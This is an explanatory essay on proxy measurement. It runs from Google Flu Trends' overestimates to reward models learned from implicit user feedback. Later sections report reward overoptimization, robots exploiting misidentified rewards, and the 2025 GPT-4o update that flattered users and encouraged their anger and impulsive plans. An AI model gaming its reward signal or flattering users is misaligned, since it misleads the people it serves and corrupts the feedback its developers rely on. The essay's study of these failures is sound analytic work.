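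Retraining helped most at the national level. Applied retrospectively to the spring wave, the updated model recovered 94% of the excess nationally, 71% in the Mid-Atlantic and 28% in New York City. In the autumn, its estimates followed the national figures closely but peaked three weeks too early in New York City. Data from one wave of a new kind had considerably improved the model's national estimates, but it still overestimated flu badly between 2011 and 2013.

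### What a held-out season can test

Cook and colleagues explain that Google checked the original model for overfitting by holding out one season when fitting it. The model's estimates correlated with ILINet about as well in that season as in the others, which suggested that it did not overfit.

This is a good test for pure coincidence. If we again treat a winter as five independent observations, an unrelated query has about a 5% chance of correlating above 0.8 with flu over one more winter, so about 30 of the 570 chance matches in the earlier calculation would pass the test. The real model's correlation averaged 0.97 on the held-out weeks, so it is very unlikely that its 45 queries had matched flu by luck alone.

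But a query that follows the calendar passes this test every time, because the held-out season was another winter. The theory of causal inference has a name for the missing ingredient. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply it to preference data under the name *latent positivity*: every combination of the underlying factors that matter must have some chance of turning up,

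0 < P(Z₁ = z₁, Z₂ = z₂) for all values z₁ and z₂

Flu was never widespread outside winter between 2003 and 2008, so the engineers could not have used data from those years to fit or test the flu model on such a case. Ginsberg and colleagues call the model's estimates for months outside the flu season unvalidated.

So the engineers had evidence that the model would work in the next ordinary winter, and it did, but they had none about how it would do in a summer epidemic.

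A model can fail outside its training conditions for two reasons. The link between basketball and flu is *spurious* because neither affects the other and both follow the calendar. The link between bronchitis and flu is real but *conditional*. Flu can lead to bronchitis, and people with bronchitis look it up, but how often this happens may depend on the virus, the patient's age and the season. In the notation used earlier, the propensity p depends on the circumstances X, which hardly varied in the training data.

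Spurious and conditional queries need different repairs. An engineer should remove a spurious query, because no refitting will make it respond to flu. A conditional query can stay if the engineer records the condition or refits the link when the condition changes. The pandemic showed which queries kept tracking the official figure and which fell behind, but outsiders could learn little more. Olson and colleagues complain that Google never disclosed the full list of queries, which made it hard to say why the model had failed.

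### Reading time as a sign of preference

Developers who infer preferences from behavior can have far less history to learn from than Google did. In the mouse and gaze study by Chang and colleagues, 59 workers made 695 comparisons between pairs of answers. Reward models given only the text stayed near 55% accuracy regardless of their size. A *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees, reached 64% with mouse and gaze data.

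That 64% is probably too high because of how the researchers chose the forest's inputs. They began with more than a hundred features, including the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 time windows. They trained a first forest on all the comparisons, kept the 50 features it weighted most heavily, and only then held out data for testing, so the test comparisons had already helped select the features. Using every feature avoided this bias and gave an accuracy of 61%, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way for 695 comparisons. The traces do carry information about preferences, but their advantage over the text alone is less certain than the increase from 55% to 64% suggests.

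The most accurate forest was less useful for training than a slightly less accurate one. Chang and colleagues used their models' predictions to train eight small language models with *direct preference optimization*, a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Another language model then scored the new answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the full forest, which was 64% accurate, raised the average score by 0.19 points, compared with 0.12 for a text-only model. A forest that used mouse data but not gaze data was 63% accurate and raised the score by 0.35. The researchers suspect that the full forest had overfitted noise in the gaze data. The mouse result is better evidence of a real link because the link also appears in a separate measure.

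Much of this link consists of people spending longer on answers they like and reading more of them. The study's design favored that behavior. The workers chose topics they had probably heard of but did not know well. They had to ask at least three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds. Because they couldn't finish early, they lost little by lingering over whatever interested them. The answers also came from widely used models that rarely made obvious mistakes.

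The link between longer reading time and a better answer could easily reverse in other settings. A programmer with a broken program copies a good fix and leaves, but may spend ten minutes working out why a bad one fails. A reader who suspects that a claim is false rereads it. Someone who asks for a date wants one line, and if they spend a long time reading the answer, the date may have been hard to find.

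Suppose that people like half of all answers, and that in relaxed reading they linger over 60% of the answers they like and 30% of the others. Lingering then means a 67% chance that they liked the answer. If programmers at work linger over 30% of the answers they like and 60% of the others, lingering means only a 33% chance. A model trained on the relaxed readers would still estimate 67% and would favor answers that waste programmers' time. Its estimates would be worse than none, whereas a link that had only weakened would make them less informative.

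To reveal this, the study would have needed the missing combinations, such as answers that people like but leave quickly, rather than more workers doing the same task. Flu in summer was a missing combination of the same kind.

### When the training correlation breaks

Researchers who study reward models call this problem *causal confusion*, when a model learns to reward something that merely accompanied the preferred behavior. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it and used simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons between attempts picked the better attempt in 97.6% of the test pairs. But a robot trained to maximize the learned reward brought the spoon toward the patient's mouth and sometimes past it,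 behind the head.

In nearly all the attempts in the data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. From that side, the distance to the mouth and the *signed* difference in position (positive in front, negative behind) shrink together, and the model had learned to reward a lower signed difference. It therefore scored a spoon behind the head higher than one in the mouth. The robot fed the patient successfully 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a second task, scratching an itch, the reward model was 93% accurate in testing, but the robot trained on it succeeded about 1% of the time.

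In these failures, unlike the flu case, the system's own optimization takes it outside its training conditions. Google's model only observed searches, and it left its training conditions when an unusual virus appeared. A system that maximizes a learned reward searches for whatever behavior scores highest, including behavior that no one compared when the reward was learned.

For chat models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a requirement called *causal invariance*. If an answer changes only in features that don't affect the true reward, such as length or style, its score should stay the same. When those features always vary along with the ones that matter, one cannot tell from an ordinary test set whether a model meets this requirement.

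Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much an ordinary test can miss. They took chatbot answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first rating plus three quarters of the second. They then built training sets that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new examples with the same correlation | Accuracy on examples with a negative correlation |
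|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost no difference between the four models. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get in practice. Truthfulness does matter to the reward here, so the model gives the wrong weights to two real factors rather than relying on a meaningless one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that the rare combinations did occur, and that enough data would in principle separate the two factors.

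Another problem arises in ordinary chatbot use, where the person who writes the request also reacts to the answer. Medical experts ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon, and may like them. A model trained on their reactions could learn that people in general like jargon. In an experiment, one simulated group judged answers by how helpful they were and another by how harmless. When each group wrote only its own kind of request, models did well on those requests, but their accuracy fell below 55% when predicting a group's preferences on the other group's requests. Assigning requests to people at random removes the problem, but a company can't do that with questions users bring themselves.

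Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested two remedies on simulated robot arms. The arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task's training data the larger cube was always the same color. When the task was to pull the cube, a reward model working from camera images was 100% accurate on new examples with the same colors as in training. When the researchers swapped the colors, accuracy fell to 5%, so the model had learned to rely on color instead of size.

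The first remedy was to train one model on four varied tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, which raised accuracy on the swapped pulling task to 59%. The second, attaching a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison, raised it to 98%. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the numerical representation of the robot's behavior, and training pushes the reward model to base the preference on differences along that direction. In a related experiment without camera images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped models that didn't use reasons, while the best method with reasons kept improving. That method also did much better than an ordinary reward model when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

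These reasons were always correct, because the researchers generated them from the rule that defined the preference. Hwang and colleagues caution that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. A user who copies an answer or looks at the screen for a long time gives no reason for doing so, so a developer who wanted one would have to interrupt and ask.

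## Changes in the search engine and in the news

The model that Google launched during the 2009 pandemic worked well for almost two years and then began to overestimate flu levels. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 21, 2011 and September 1, 2013. Few people noticed during the first winter. In February 2013, a news article in *Nature* reported that Google's estimate of the season's peak was almost double the official one.

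The first winter's errors escaped attention partly because Google measured them in percentage points. *Google Disease Trends*, which Copeland, Romano and colleagues at Google published later in 2013, puts the largest error in a national estimate before the 2012–13 season at 1.13 percentage points and the average at 0.30. The largest came in the first week of 2012, when the model put ILI at 2.86% of doctor visits and CDC's figure was 1.74%. Flu was scarce that winter, so an error of 1.13 points meant the estimate was about 65% too high. Lazer and colleagues calculate that the error at the start of 2013 was about five times as large in percentage points. In proportion to the official figure, it was only about twice as large.

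Google cared most about when a flu season starts and peaks, and less about the number of cases. It reviewed the model after every season but kept the 2009 version because the results looked good. In the winter of 2012–13, the model got both the size and the timing of the season wrong. Copeland and colleagues give the figures for five weeks, along with what the model would have estimated if Google had retrained it on data from 2003 to 2012.

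| Week beginning | CDC's figure | Live model | Live model ÷ CDC | Retrained model | Retrained model ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.30 | 6.17% | 1.02 |
| December 30, 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.85 | 6.38% | 1.37 |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.33 | 7.62% | 1.76 |
| January 13, 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.34 | 8.21% | 1.82 |
| January 20, 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.23 | 7.44% | 1.76 |

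The CDC's figure peaked in the week before New Year and Google's estimate peaked three weeks later, a delay that *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* also reports. Between the two peaks, the CDC's figure fell by a quarter while Google's estimate rose by a third. The holiday may explain part of the CDC's peak, because people put off routine appointments over Christmas and the sick then make up a larger share of those who do see a doctor. But the CDC's figure stayed roughly flat through the first half of January, when Google's estimate passed 10%.

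### Searches that Google suggested

In March 2014, Lazer and colleagues argued that the errors came at least partly from *algorithm dynamics*, meaning changes that engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it. Both kinds of change were altering the searches Google received, while the flu model depended on a given share of flu searches always corresponding to the same amount of flu.

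A suggested search can raise the estimate without any change in illness. Suppose people make a million searches in a week, and 10,000 of them, or 1%, are on the model's list. Google then adds a link to "flu or cold" below the results for flu searches, and users click it 20 times for every 100 searches on the list. Each click runs another search. If "flu or cold" is on the list, the count rises to 12,000 and the share to about 1.2%. With an exponent β₁ near 1, the estimate of ILI also rises by about 20%, and it stays too high as long as the link stays up. If "flu or cold" is not on the list, the clicks add only to the total number of searches, and the estimate falls slightly.

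Google made several changes of this kind. In June 2011, two months before the run of overestimates began, it started to show clickable lists of related searches, which *Organizing lists of related searches* (Provine, 2011) presents as a help to people starting longer research. In February 2012, it began to answer symptom searches with a list of possible conditions. *Improving health searches, because your health matters* (Zeiger, 2012) explains that people who searched for a symptom often went on to search for a related condition, and that Google wanted to make this easier. Someone with a cold who typed "fever and cough" might now reach a search for flu in one click.

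Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012) lists 40 changes made in February. One made related searches appear for many more queries. Another refreshed the data used to generate these suggestions, including the queries that users typed one after another. Suggestions based on consecutive queries can create a feedback loop. If people often search for flu and then for flu treatments, Google suggests treatments to the next person who searches for flu, and more people then search for both in that order.

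The critics used Google Correlate to connect the errors with particular searches. This public tool took a weekly series of numbers and returned the queries whose volumes followed it most closely. They compared the queries that matched Google's flu estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu closely tracked the errors in Google's estimates. The new features could plausibly have increased both kinds of search by suggesting treatments to people who looked up flu and diagnoses to people who looked up symptoms.

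This evidence is indirect. Google never published the queries in its model, so outsiders could not check whether they included the searches that tracked the errors. Google Correlate used only national data, whereas Google had built the model from regional correlations. The tool also returned none of the example queries mentioned in Google's papers. Even the match between searches and errors does not establish that the search engine was the cause, because alarming news could also have led healthy people to look up flu treatments or ask whether a runny nose was a cold or the flu.

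The announcements support the critics less than their dates suggest. The critics took the June 2011 change to mean that Google was recommending treatments to people who searched for flu, but Provine's examples are Greek philosophers, Van Gogh's paintings and the casts of films. Google added the list of possible diagnoses in February 2012, a month after the model had overestimated flu by 65%. The critics also cited a count of 86 changes to Google search in June and July 2012. That count comes from Google's *Search quality highlights* (2012), which mostly covers such things as live sports results, the calculator and the weather. Four changes concern autocomplete, which suggests queries as the user types, and one makes the suggested refinements more varied. None mentions health. The list shows that Google changed its search engine constantly, but it doesn't connect any of the changes to flu.

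The effect would also have had to be large. To raise the estimate by 65%, every 100 searches on the list would have had to lead to 65 more. That is hard to believe if the extra clicks came only from people already searching for flu, but more plausible if suggestions also drew from the much larger group of people who had typed something broader, such as "cough".

### Searches that the news prompted

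The 2012–13 flu season began early and was severe, and in January New York State declared a public health emergency. Copeland and colleagues, engineers at Google, conclude that heavy news coverage led worried people to search for flu, and that the model counted their searches as signs of illness.

Google had seen this happen on a small scale. When the service opened in November 2008, *The New York Times* printed one of the model's queries as an example, and traffic on that query rose immediately. The engineers kept the rest of the queries secret for this reason. They also built "spike detectors", which compared each new count with the range expected from past variation and removed sudden jumps. They had found that most news-driven jumps lasted three to seven days, and they designed the detectors for jumps of that length. In 2012–13 the extra searching lasted for most of the season, so the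 detectors did not remove it.

In the week of January 13, the estimate was 2.34 times the official figure. If β₁ is again close to 1, people were making about 2.34 times as many searches on the list as the amount of illness warranted. If healthy people normally make half of those searches, they would have had to search about 3.7 times as often as usual to produce this excess, which is a big increase but not an absurd one during a declared emergency.

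Twitter data show that the news changed what people wrote about flu that winter. In *National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter*, Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze (2013) used about 12,000 hand-labeled tweets from earlier seasons to train a program to separate tweets by or about people who had the flu from tweets that only mentioned it, such as those from people who hoped not to catch it. Between October 2012 and May 2013, the weekly number of tweets about actual infections had a correlation of 0.93 with CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of tweets containing flu keywords.

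The keyword count jumped after a CDC press release on December 3, again around January 1, when many outlets ran stories about an epidemic, and again in early April, when the CDC held a press conference about bird flu in China. The number of infection tweets barely changed each time. The infection count has a smaller advantage in tracking how the series accelerates and slows from week to week, where the correlations were 0.82 and 0.78, a difference that could be due to chance. A tweet usually contains enough words to tell whether its author is ill, while a search for "flu symptoms" looks the same whether the person is sick or only worried.

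Google's estimates may have made the coverage worse. Duclos (2019) argues in *Algorithmic futures* that reporters used the inflated figures as evidence of a terrible season, which prompted more searches and inflated the figures further. He cites headlines from early 2013 such as "The Google Flu Chart That's Blowing Everyone's Mind". Even after the season, InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* described 10.56% of doctor visits as 10.56% of the population, which made the number sound far more alarming than it was.

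The strength of such a loop depends on a single number. Suppose that outside news inflates the estimate by e percentage points, and that every point of overestimate generates enough extra coverage and searching to add another g points. The total error is

e + ge + g²e + … = e/(1 − g), if g is less than 1.

If outside news adds 2 points and g is 0.5, the error grows to 4 points. If g is 0.1, it grows only to 2.2. Journalists did write about the estimates, so g was above zero, but the headlines do not show whether it was large enough to matter, and Duclos does not measure it.

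### One error or two

Lazer and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the news was the main cause. The estimates were already far too high in 2011–12, before the surge in coverage. News coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 was probably at least as heavy as coverage in 2012–13, yet the updated model fits those periods well. Finally, Google published a chart comparing news coverage with the model's errors as evidence. The chart is presented as starting in 2004 but appears to show coverage only from 2010 on, so it omits both earlier scares.

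The argument from earlier scares is weaker than it looks, because Google built the updated model on data that included both. A query that shot up with the bird flu headlines while ILI stayed at an ordinary level would have fit CDC's figures poorly, so the selection procedure would have tended to reject it. The model's good fit in those months is therefore little evidence of how well it would perform in a new scare. It also did well on new data in the autumn of 2009, but flu was widespread then, so sick people and worried people were searching at the same time, and the model could be accurate without distinguishing between them.

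The 2009 update may even have made the model more sensitive to news. It largely replaced queries about related illnesses with queries containing the word "flu", which healthy people may search for after seeing it in a headline. Copeland and colleagues ask whether the update had unforeseen side effects. Greater sensitivity to news is a plausible one, although they don't test for it.

The argument from the winter of 2011–12 is stronger, but it refutes only the claim that news caused all of the error. A persistent error and a peak error can have different causes. A permanent new feature on the results page should raise the ratio of Google's estimate to CDC's figure and keep it high, while heavy news coverage should raise it temporarily. The ratio was about 1.65 in the first week of 2012, 1.30 in the week before New Year 2013, and 2.34 three weeks later. A constant factor can't produce those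 ratios, and such a fast increase points to something that happened in January 2013.

The retrained model supports this reading. Its training data ran through 2012, so it could adjust to any lasting effect of the features that Google added in 2011 and early 2012. Its estimate was almost exactly right in the week before New Year but 82% too high three weeks later. Retraining would have removed 2.35 of the 6.04 points of error in the worst week, and the other 3.69 points came from something that the earlier data did not capture. News coverage is the best candidate. Search suggestions could still have amplified its effect, since a reader who searches for flu because of a headline sees the same links as everyone else.

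A third explanation, for the winter before, is that the model may have relied partly on searches about illnesses other than flu. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) had access to the query data because two of them worked on Google's flu team. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, they rebuilt the original method and retrained it before each season on all earlier data, so their estimates are not identical to those Google published. They then removed one query at a time to see how much each contributed. Between December 2011 and April 2012, the query "rsv" supplied 24.5% of the signal on average, more than "flu symptoms" at 17.5%. RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) is a different infection that also spreads in winter. Other influential queries included "benzonatate", a cough medicine, and "symptoms of pneumonia".

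The winter of 2011–12 was mild for flu. If RSV was about as common as usual, people would have kept searching for it, and a model that treated those searches as a sign of flu would have overestimated. The same problem with conditional queries had led to an underestimate in the 2009 pandemic. The numbers come from a reconstruction, but they include the measured effect of a specific query, and neither of the other explanations has such a measurement for that winter.

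The reconstruction missed CDC's figures by 33% on average in 2011–12, but by only 9.5% in 2012–13, and by 16% in that season's ten worst weeks of flu. The 2012–13 results are hard to reconcile with those of Copeland and colleagues' retrained model, which was at least 76% too high in three of the five weeks they report. Lampos and colleagues reselected their queries each season, but Copeland and colleagues do not say whether they did. If reselecting queries was enough to avoid most of the error, the news must have inflated some flu searches much more than others.

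For the 2013–14 season, Google's engineers used a measure of news coverage to reduce the influence of queries that surged with it, and they gave each query its own weight instead of adding them all together. If news coverage and crude weighting had been the only problems, these changes should have eliminated the overestimates. But Lazer and colleagues found that the new estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and about 30% too high at the peak. They add that one season can't settle the matter, and that the changes may simply have lowered all the estimates.

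### The records that would settle it

Google could have answered most of these questions from its search logs. If the logs recorded whether a user typed a query or clicked on a suggestion, an analyst could test whether the suggestions caused the overestimate of 2011–12 by removing the clicked searches, running the model again, and checking whether the overestimate disappeared. Copeland and colleagues do not mention such a test or say whether the model counted clicked suggestions.

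Experiments would be better still. A company can show a new feature to some randomly chosen users and not to others, then compare how often the two groups search for flu. Both groups are exposed to the same news and viruses, so any difference beyond chance comes from the feature.

A comparison between countries would be a rougher test. Flu Trends covered 29 countries, but according to Provine, the related searches that Google added in June 2011 appeared only in English and only on google.com. If that feature caused the overestimates, the model should have stayed accurate in countries where most people used another version of Google. The comparison would have to allow for differences in how countries count flu.

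To test the news explanation, researchers would need a record of coverage going back to 2004, preferably by state. They could then look for places with a lot of coverage and little flu. Lazer and colleagues point out that such a record contains nothing private, yet Google neither released it nor explained how it had measured coverage. One file that Google did release was supposed to contain the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years but contained the original model's instead. The critics discovered the error by finding an old copy of the website in the Internet Archive.

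*InformationWeek* concluded that a company measuring public behavior has to keep its algorithm private, or people will distort the data. That was true of the query printed in *The New York Times*, but secrecy also kept outsiders from finding out that a search for another virus accounted for a quarter of the signal.

None of these records would show directly whether a particular searcher was ill. Finding that out requires asking people, and *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* adds survey responses to search data. A survey of what people searched for and whether they were sick measures p, the chance that a sick person leaves the trace, and q, the chance that a healthy person does. An increase in q during heavy news coverage would be strong evidence that worried readers caused the error.

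### Chatbots and AI answers

People can now ask about their symptoms in places other than Google. Roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users ask it about health each week, according to OpenAI data in EMARKETER's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released those data, so that was about 200 million people. Google has no record of their questions unless they also search for them there.

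In the earlier made-up example, 2% of people had flu and the search rate was 1.58%. If a third of the sick searchers switch to a chatbot, the rate falls to 1.38%. An analyst using the old relationship between searches and illness would infer that 1.3% of people are ill instead of 2%. Google's model used shares of all searches, so a general decline in searching would not lower its estimate. The estimate would still fall if people moved health questions to chatbots faster than other questions.

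Google's results page now also includes AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model and shown above the links. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites a July 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which 65% of people who used search engines to look up symptoms or conditions had seen AI-written answers at the top of the results. It also cites BrightEdge figures for December 2025, when 89% of healthcare keywords brought up an AI Overview. The suggestions of 2011 and 2012 encouraged people to search again, but a summary that already covers the symptoms, the treatments and the difference between flu and a cold may make another search unnecessary. If so, the same number of sick people would produce fewer searches, and a model trained on older data would underestimate flu.

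But chatbots can also add searches. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 42% of people who had asked AI about their health then looked for more information online or elsewhere to check the answer. The net effect could be to raise or lower search volume, and it may differ between a person with a mild cough and one with a high fever. After consulting the AI, 40% spoke to a health care provider, and 22% made or changed a doctor's appointment, so chatbots' advice can also change the official figure used as the reference.

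Xu, Du and Gardner (2026) find in *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations* that, across US states, Google searches for symptoms become less useful for predicting how many people will later go to the hospital with respiratory illness as people use language models more. This is what one would expect if sick people were asking language models instead of searching Google. However, the finding is an association, and other changes during the same years might explain it.

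The search data can also change. Most researchers outside Google rely on Google Trends, a public service that reports how often people search for a given query. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends* (2025) finds that its data have recently become noisier and contain more zeros, even for queries that used to be stable. The service reports a zero when too few people search for something, to protect their privacy. It also draws a new sample each day, so two researchers who download the same history on different days get different numbers, and updates to its algorithm change the reported volumes over time. Any of these problems could make symptom searches worse at predicting illness, even if sick people searched exactly as before.

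The two causes should leave different patterns. If chatbots are responsible, searches should lose their predictive value first in the states where people adopted chatbots first. A change in Google's sampling would affect all states at about the same time, and extra zeros would weaken the predictions most in small states, where fewer people search. These patterns could overlap if the early adopters also live in the larger states, so an analyst would have to compare states of similar size.

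Researchers still study search data as a way to forecast illness. *Can Symptom Search Trends Forecast Respiratory Virus Patient Counts?* uses 270 weeks of Korean records to test whether searches on Google and Naver, a Korean search engine, can predict the number of patients without any past patient counts. Such a model depends entirely on the link between searching and illness, and has no recent official figure to correct it when that link changes.

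### Traces that an interface or a program creates

An AI company that infers preferences from behavior also controls the page where that behavior happens. Meta's developers, for example, used predictions of whether a user would continue a conversation. Suppose 40% of users write back within ten minutes, and the company then adds suggested questions below each answer. If a tenth of the users who would have left tap one, the rate rises to 46%, though the answers are no better. A model trained on the new log will rate the answers as more engaging, just as a flu model would have counted clicks on "flu or cold" as signs of illness.

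A better answer can also lower the rate. If the chatbot starts to include the information that people usually ask for next, some of them will leave satisfied after one answer instead of two. If a tenth of the users who used to write back do this, the rate drops from 40% to 36%, and a developer who reads continuation as approval will conclude that the change was a mistake.

News can have a similar effect. After reports that a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice, users may ask it more questions to check its answers. Logged conversations would get longer while users trusted the answers less. The company could not find the cause in its own records, because the product had not changed.

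Some behavioral traces don't come from people. In *Response* (2014), a reply to the Twitter study, Lazer and colleagues agreed that tweets had scientific potential but warned that companies could manipulate them and that bots could be hired to post for the highest bidder. Preference data can have the same defect even when nobody intends to deceive. Cursor treats an edit that stays in the user's code as a sign that the edit was right. If a programmer lets an AI agent review the edits, and the agent keeps every edit that passes the automated tests, then an edit's survival shows that it passed the tests. The programmer may never have seen it. If the company logged who accepted each edit, it could count these cases separately. Otherwise, it could mistake growing use of agents for growing satisfaction among programmers.

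## Systems that act on the preferences they infer

Google's flu model estimated flu levels from search counts but could not act on the searches it measured. The estimates Google published may have contributed to news coverage that led to more searches, as Duclos argues, but Google never adjusted the model to increase searches. Developers who train a chatbot on implicit feedback do adjust it to increase the behavior they measure. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that users copy, keep or reply to, whether or not users like those answers better.

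### Performative prediction and Goodhart's law

A prediction is *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that it helps to bring about:

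PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a single case and ℓ is the model's error on it. The parameters appear twice because changing them alters both the predictions and the cases.

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example is a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε sets how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome toward itself. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is +1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when no model is in use. A developer who fits a model to those data and deploys it then sees 74% heads. After the model is refitted and redeployed, the rate rises to 74.8%, and after a few more rounds it settles at 75%. The model is then *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining no longer changes it. Retraining doesn't always settle like this, but Perdomo and colleagues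 prove that it does if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data.

At the stable point, the prediction is exactly right, so a developer who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, even though 5 of the 75 percentage points exist only because of the model. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts an 83% chance of heads when the true figure is 77%. This prediction also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average error by more than the wrong probability raises it.

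*Goodhart's law* comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them for the sake of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which the copying example can illustrate.

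| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The most copied answers include some that users copied by chance |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur where the old relation no longer holds | The most copied answers of all are templates that people paste without reading |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure without affecting the goal | The company enlarges the copy button |
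| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | A marketer runs bots that copy answers naming a product |

Performativity and Goodhart effects can each occur without the other. The bank's forecast is performative even though the bank does not want to cause defaults. A developer who picks the most copied answers from last year's log gets a regressional Goodhart effect even if no user sees the selected answers. Training a chatbot on live feedback can produce both effects, because developers optimize for the trace and users respond to the trained chatbot.

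### How much of a gain is real

Suppose that the score of an answer is S = G + Z, where G is how much people like it and Z is an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average preference among answers with a given score:

E[G | S] = E[G] + (S − E[S]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

If G and Z have equal variance, the fraction is one half. If each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.55 points above the mean on average, but people will like it only 1.77 points more than an average answer. The rest is error. This isn't drift, because the relation between score and preference across all 100 answers hasn't changed. The developer has picked an answer by its score, and high-scoring answers tend to have large errors in their favor.

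The real share of the gain shrinks if training can move the error more easily than the preference. For example, it takes much less training to make a chatbot praise every question than to make it answer hard questions correctly. Suppose training can raise the average preference by a and the average error by b, with the total change to the model limited by a² + (b/k)² = 1, where k is how many times easier it is to move the error. The score rises by a + b, and the largest rise comes when b = k²a, so the real share of the gain is 1/(1 + k²). That is a half when k is 1, a fifth when k is 2 and a tenth when k is 3.

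In both calculations, people still end up with somewhat better answers. Gao and colleagues found that they can also end up with worse ones. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large reward model played the part of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The team then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one. Its score rose at first and then fell. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the best, the true gain followed

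R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. More comparisons and larger reward models helped. A penalty on changing the chat model worked only like stopping early.

Optimizing a measure hard can be merely wasteful or can do damage, depending partly on how often the measure has very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with normally distributed errors, a higher score continues to mean a better answer, though less and less reliably. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them. They estimate that even a measure that correlates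 with the goal at 0.99, which would have looked excellent by the standards of the flu model, can then become counterproductive for anyone who selects fewer than about the top 14% of answers.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

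Adding a new reward signal can weaken an old one that is still in use. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall. If they make up four tenths, it scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show that a change in weighting alone can reverse which answer training favors.

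Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

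After two days of monitoring, including user feedback, the company concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests look good.

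The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will show an improvement. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' reactions, but they did not measure sycophancy, which left the testers' judgment as the only hint of a problem.

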